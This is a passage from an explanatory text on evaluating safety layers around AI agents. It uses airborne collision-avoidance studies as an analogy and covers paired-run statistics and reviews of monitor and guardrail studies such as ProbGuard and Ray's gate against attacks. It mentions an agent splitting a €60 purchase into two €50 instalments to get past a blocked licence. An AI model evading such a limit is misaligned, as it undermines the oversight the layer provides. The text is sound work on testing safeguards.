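The relative guarantee holds if this risk ratio is at most 1. Since the simulation runs each encounter both with and without TCAS, engineers can split the ratio into two parts. Near collisions that happen in both runs are *unresolved*, and those that happen only with TCAS are induced. Dividing each count by the number of near collisions without TCAS gives the two parts. Near collisions that happen only without TCAS are *resolved*, the aviation term for prevented.

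Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from a statistical model of US airspace, built from nine months of radar data and 393,077 real encounters. Without TCAS, about 0.3% of encounters ended in a near collision, so a plain random sample of 500,000 would contain about 1,550. The same sample would contain only about 5 near collisions induced by TCAS if all pilots followed their advisories. They therefore used *importance sampling*, which simulates dangerous encounters more often than they occur and gives each one less weight in the result.

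| Version 7.1 | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and follow it | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| Both have TCAS, but one ignores it | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |
| Only one has TCAS | – | – | 12.29% |

TCAS easily satisfies the inequality in all three situations. It does not have pathwise dominance, because some near collisions happen only with TCAS. When both crews follow their advisories, it prevents about 320 near collisions for each one it induces. When one crew ignores its advisory, the ratio drops to 22. The induced rate rises 14-fold because the responding crew manoeuvres assuming the other aircraft will go the opposite way.

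Real pilots often follow advisories less closely than those in the first row. Kuchar and Drumm studied eight months of pilots' responses to climb advisories around Boston. Only 13% of the responses were as quick and as strong as the response assumed in TCAS. In another 63%, the pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction. Some of them had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to follow the advisory.

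The risk ratio also depends on the mix of encounters. In a model of European airspace, version 7.1 had a risk ratio of 2.0% when both crews followed their advisories, 20.2% when one ignored its advisory and 22.1% when only one aircraft had TCAS. These ratios differ from those in the American model partly because more of the European aircraft were climbing or descending, which makes their paths harder to predict. In the American model, the previous version of TCAS had a risk ratio of 10.8% against unequipped aircraft in level flight and 16.1% against those changing altitude. A developer who tests an agent on unusually easy tasks could similarly overestimate how well its layer works.

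The International Civil Aviation Organization sets target risk ratios of 0.18 when the other aircraft has no collision-avoidance system and 0.04 when it has one and responds. Version 7.1 meets both targets in the American model, with ratios of 0.123 and 0.016. In the European model, it misses the first target with 0.221 and meets the second with 0.020. This doesn't mean that it fails the standard, which specifies its own set of encounters, but it shows that a target means little unless the encounters are specified. A target for the whole ratio also doesn't limit induced near collisions separately, so a system could meet the 0.04 target even if it induced every near collision that remained.

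### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo jet and a Russian passenger jet were on a collision course at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, after errors at the air traffic control centre. Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS issued commands for the same crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction and the DHL crew followed the TCAS command, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,940 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

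The collision was probably an induced violation. Without TCAS, the DHL jet would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet. If the Russian jet had descended exactly as it did, it would have been 1,060 feet below the DHL jet at the moment of the collision. But nobody can rerun that night, and the Russian crew might have descended differently if TCAS hadn't been telling them to climb.

TCAS can reverse its advisories when a situation gets worse, and a reversal would have instructed the Russian crew to descend, which they were already doing. Kuchar and Drumm explain that the decision to reverse belonged to the unit with the lower address, which was on the Russian jet. That unit predicted the flight path on the assumption that its own crew was climbing as instructed, so its predictions didn't indicate a need for a reversal until the last few seconds. Giving the decision to the DHL jet's unit probably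 wouldn't have helped, because TCAS allowed reversals only when the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart vertically, and these two stayed closer than that throughout their descent.

The layer's fault was therefore a false assumption about how the core would react to an override. After the accident, researchers found ten events in which one aircraft manoeuvred against its advisory, TCAS did not reverse its advisories, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. The European air safety organisation Eurocontrol estimated that such situations arose more than fifty times a year in Europe and could cause a collision every four years.

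Version 7.1 checks whether the aircraft is following its advisory, and it drops the 100-foot rule. Engineers tested these changes by running the same encounters with the old and new rules. In encounters where one crew ignored its advisory and the new rules made a difference, the new rules prevented near collisions in 22% and induced them in 2%.

Espindle and colleagues made the same comparison for the whole of version 7.1, which also replaces a confusing spoken instruction. In their table, when one crew ignores its advisory, 1.87 near collisions per ten million flight hours occur only with the old version and 0.063 occur only with the new version. That is a ratio of 30 to 1, but they report 3.7 to 1 in the text. The identity for paired runs requires the difference between the two rates to equal the fall in the overall rate, which is about 1.4 per ten million hours according to their other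 figures. The table implies a fall of 1.81 and the text implies 1.36, so the smaller ratio is probably more accurate.

### A third aircraft and a slow pilot

An aircraft manoeuvring to avoid a second aircraft can also fly into the path of a third. *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith, 2009) simulated a million encounters in which an aircraft with TCAS met two without it. The study analysed the 253,720 encounters in which TCAS had to deal with both at once, and compared them with the same encounters without the third aircraft.

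| Near collisions | One other aircraft | Two other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 39,711 | 39,327 |
| Unresolved | 316 | 700 |
| Induced | 203 | 1,055 |

The number of induced near collisions rises fivefold. Part of the increase is unavoidable because there is a second aircraft to come close to. In one simulated case, TCAS directed the crew to descend away from the first aircraft, then detected the second one below and directed them to stop descending. The second instruction came too late, and their aircraft had a near collision with the second aircraft that would not have happened without TCAS.

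Billingsley and colleagues also report risk ratios for these encounters, which are not simple ratios of the counts in the table. The ratio was 13.3% with the rules for handling several aircraft. It would have been 71.8% if TCAS had reacted to only one of the two aircraft, and 2.7% if it could have avoided each independently. A layer that checks for one kind of danger can be much less effective when its fallback creates another.

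In extreme cases, TCAS can break the inequality by adding more risk than it removes. This can happen when the pilot reacts so late that the situation has changed before the aircraft carries out each instruction. Kuchar and Drumm describe simulations of the Global Hawk, an unmanned aircraft whose pilot sits on the ground and reacts with a delay. The risk ratio rises sharply once the delay exceeds 10 to 15 seconds.

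### From TCAS to ACAS X

Engineers have since developed a successor, ACAS X, which replaces most of the hand-written rules with a table of numbers. Katz and colleagues describe how a computer calculates the table in advance, working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each situation and each advisory, including no advisory, it estimates the expected future penalty. Collisions carry a large penalty, and alerts and reversals carry small ones. The calculation allows for random movements by the other aircraft and for pilots who respond late.

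Like the risk-to-go test, this compares what is likely to happen after each option. When a collision is imminent and neither a climb nor a descent could prevent it, the table recommends doing nothing. However, the comparison assumes that ACAS X will keep giving advisories afterwards, and it balances safety against unnecessary alerts. It therefore doesn't prove that an aircraft is safer with ACAS X than without it, which engineers still have to show in simulations.

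In 2025, Katz and colleagues described ACAS X as an accepted international standard, while TCAS remained the system regulators required. They estimated that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and respond. These factors match the risk ratios Espindle and colleagues found.

### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 pairs of runs for an office agent, with these results:

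| | With layer: violation | With layer: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without layer: violation | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Without layer: no violation | 12 | 9,888 | 9,900 |
| Total | 32 | 9,968 | 10,000 |

In aviation terms, the risk ratio is 32%, made up of 20% unresolved and 12% induced. The layer prevented 80 violations and induced 12, so the risk fell by 68 in 10,000, or 0.68 percentage points. If b is the number of prevented violations, c the number of induced ones and n the number of pairs, the standard error of the change is

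√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of 0.096 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from −0.87 to −0.49 points. If the developer had instead run 10,000 scenarios with the layer and a different 10,000 without it, and found the same totals of 32 and 100, the standard error would have been 0.114 points. The unpaired test would need about 43% more runs to be as precise.

Pairing helps much more when the layer rarely changes the outcome. If the layer had prevented 5 violations and induced 1, the standard error would be 0.024 points with pairing and 0.139 without. The unpaired test would need about 32 times as many runs, because nearly all its uncertainty would come from violations that the layer doesn't affect.

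A simple test for whole-run dominance uses only the 92 pairs with different outcomes. If the layer made no difference to the overall risk, each of these pairs would be equally likely to be a prevented or an induced violation, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or fewer heads in 92 tosses is less than one in a billion. The lighter gate in Ray's study prevented 29 attacks and apparently induced 22. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 40% of the time.

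The paired test also measures the induced rate directly. Here it is 0.12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.21%. Totals of 100 and 32 from an unpaired test would be consistent with any number of induced violations from 0 to 32. Like any claim about individual runs, the paired figure still depends on how the simulator turns random numbers into events.

If the developer finds no induced violations, the rate may still be above zero. When the true rate is x, the chance of seeing none in n pairs is (1 − x)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when x is about 3/n, so 3/n is an upper bound with 95% confidence. For 10,000 pairs, the bound is 0.03%. That is reassuring if the core's risk is 1%, but not if it is 0.01%, because the layer could then triple the risk or more. No number of pairs can prove pathwise dominance, though a single induced violation is enough to refute it.

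Real-world trials are usually far too small for this. Katz and colleagues report that two rounds of flight tests for the airliner version of ACAS X included 279 scripted encounters. Even if each flight had a perfectly matched counterpart, finding no induced near collisions would show only that they occur in less than about 1.1% of encounters. That bound is more than three times the rate of near collisions in the American model without any collision-avoidance system. The test flights also kept the aircraft safely apart at all times. They were meant to check the simulations and find faults. The risk estimates came from the simulations.

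### Sharing randomness between two language-model runs

To pair two runs of a language-model agent, a developer has to control how the model chooses each *token*, a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible token. The developer can use the Gumbel-max model to choose among them, with each token as a possible outcome. If both runs use the same random numbers, they produce the same text until their inputs differ.

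After an override, the two runs have different inputs, but sharing random numbers still helps. Suppose the core starts its next message with "Pay" with probability 0.7 and "Open" otherwise, and a refusal in its history lowers the 0.7 to 0.6. The runs then choose different words 10% of the time if they share random numbers, and 46% of the time if their numbers are independent. Most of the differences in the independent case are unrelated to the refusal.

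In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Benz et al. (2025) use shared randomness to compare language models. On benchmark questions, they find that this can lead to the same conclusions as independent sampling with fewer samples. But when people judge models by comparing their answers in pairs, the two methods can rank three or more models differently, even with unlimited data. The induced rate also depends on how runs are paired, while each agent's overall risk does not.

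The developer should assign a separate set of random numbers to each call and each position in the text. If both runs instead take numbers in order from one list, a refusal that leads the core to write three extra words will shift every later number, and the runs will no longer match.

Even then, two runs with the same inputs may differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences in token probabilities are tiny, but they occasionally change which token is chosen, and every later call then starts from a different history. This can happen even if the model always chooses the most probable token, because the top two may be almost tied.

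A developer can measure the effect of imperfect pairing by running the core against itself, with no layer in either run. Suppose the core has a 10% risk on every task and the two runs are independent. In 9% of pairs, only the second run will contain a violation. A developer who had added a layer to the second run might have blamed the layer for all of these violations. Imperfect pairing inflates the prevented and induced counts equally on average, so it makes the estimate of the overall change in risk less precise but doesn't bias it.

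*Branching* avoids the problem up to the first override, because there is only one run until then. The developer runs the agent once, saves its complete state when the trigger fires, and continues from there in two copies, one with the layer and one without. Branching also takes less computation: if the trigger fires in 12.5% of runs, 10,000 scenarios need 1,250 extra continuations instead of 10,000 extra runs. Repeating both continuations several times shows whether a particular override raised the risk on average. The method cannot detect changes that the layer causes before it intervenes, such as delays, so the developer has to check for those separately by comparing the core alone with the layer in shadow mode.

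### Tools that nobody can replay

Branching requires a copy of everything the agent can affect. A developer can copy a virtual computer with its files and databases, but not a bank or a supplier. Recordings of a tool's earlier responses can replace the tool only until the two runs differ. For example, after the layer blocks the €60 software licence, the core may request a price from another supplier, and the recording won't contain that supplier's reply.

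A simulated supplier can answer any question, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation. If the simulated supplier never offers to split the bill into two instalments of €50, the test will miss the induced violation in the licence example.

Aircraft simulations can have the same weakness when the other aircraft follows a script and so does not react to the first aircraft's manoeuvres. In April 2005, an aircraft near Boston was descending on TCAS advice when another aircraft, which had no TCAS, also began to descend. Kuchar and Drumm presume its pilot had seen the first aircraft and was trying to avoid it. TCAS reversed its advice only as they passed, and they came within 100 feet vertically and 0.3 nautical miles horizontally.

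If no simulation is good enough, the firm can assign real tasks at random to the agent with or without the layer. This measures the overall change in risk but doesn't separate prevented from induced violations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 2% to 1%, the firm would need about 2,300 tasks in each group, so the core would handle about 2,300 real tasks without the layer.

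### What ProbGuard's results can tell us

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that tries to predict violations. The monitor reduces the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. From 30 recorded runs of each task, it estimates how likely each situation is to lead to each of the others. It then calculates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes when this falls below a threshold, either by stopping the agent or by adding a warning to its prompt and letting it continue.

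They tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI:

| Monitoring | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Every setting reduced the share of unsafe runs, which supports whole-run dominance for this agent and these tasks. But Wang and colleagues report average rates, not the outcomes of matched runs, so the table doesn't show how many violations the monitor induced.

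The two settings with a threshold of 0.9 give a rough bound if we assume that both first intervene at the same points and that stopping the agent never causes a violation. Under these assumptions, the 2.60% of runs that are unsafe with stopping are violations that the monitor missed or caught too late, and they would also have happened without it. The warning setting has another 11.47% of unsafe runs, in which the agent carried on after a warning. Only these can contain induced violations, so the induced rate is between 0 and 11.47%, and the prevented rate is between 26.56% and 38.03%.

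The assumption about stopping may be too generous. An agent that stops while the stove is on leaves it on, and the danger disappears only if the simulation ends at that point.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Without monitoring, the two percentages add up to 100%, so every run seems to have been either unsafe or complete. With stopping at 0.9, they add up to 13%, so the monitor must have stopped about 87% of runs, including roughly 82% of those that would have ended safely. About 44% of interventions were true alarms, which is also the break-even hazard for the fallback. After a warning, only about 13% of runs became unsafe, so warnings did far more good than harm.

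The result could be different for a safer agent. With a core risk of 5% and the same alarm rates, the break-even hazard would be 5.6%. If 13% of the runs with a warning still became unsafe, the monitor would raise the risk from 5% to about 11%. The hazard would probably be lower for a safer agent, since most of its warnings would be false alarms. But to predict the hazard, a developer would need to know how often a warning turns a safe run into an unsafe one, which can't be determined from average rates.

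Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor's predictions in a driving simulator. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms in safe runs and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds' notice of a violation, depending on the scenario. Raising the threshold to 0.5 increased the false-alarm rate to 75% and left the shortest notice at 0.01 seconds, which is too short to prevent a violation.

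Other tests of guardrails for agents have also reported average rates. Pandya and colleagues, for example, found that the ordinary driver failed in 25.4% of runs with the guardrail's advice, so the induced rate could be anywhere from 0 to 25.4%. None of Baheri and Wei's 1,050 runs with the layer ended in harm, so none contained an induced violation, however the runs are paired. The 95% upper bound on the induced rate is about 0.3% for that mix of agents and tasks.

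Ray's study is an exception, since it counts the attacks that succeeded only with the gate. But the paired runs didn't share their random draws, so some of these attacks may have done so by chance. Running the ungated agent twice on the same 389 tasks would show how many attacks to expect to succeed in only one run by chance.
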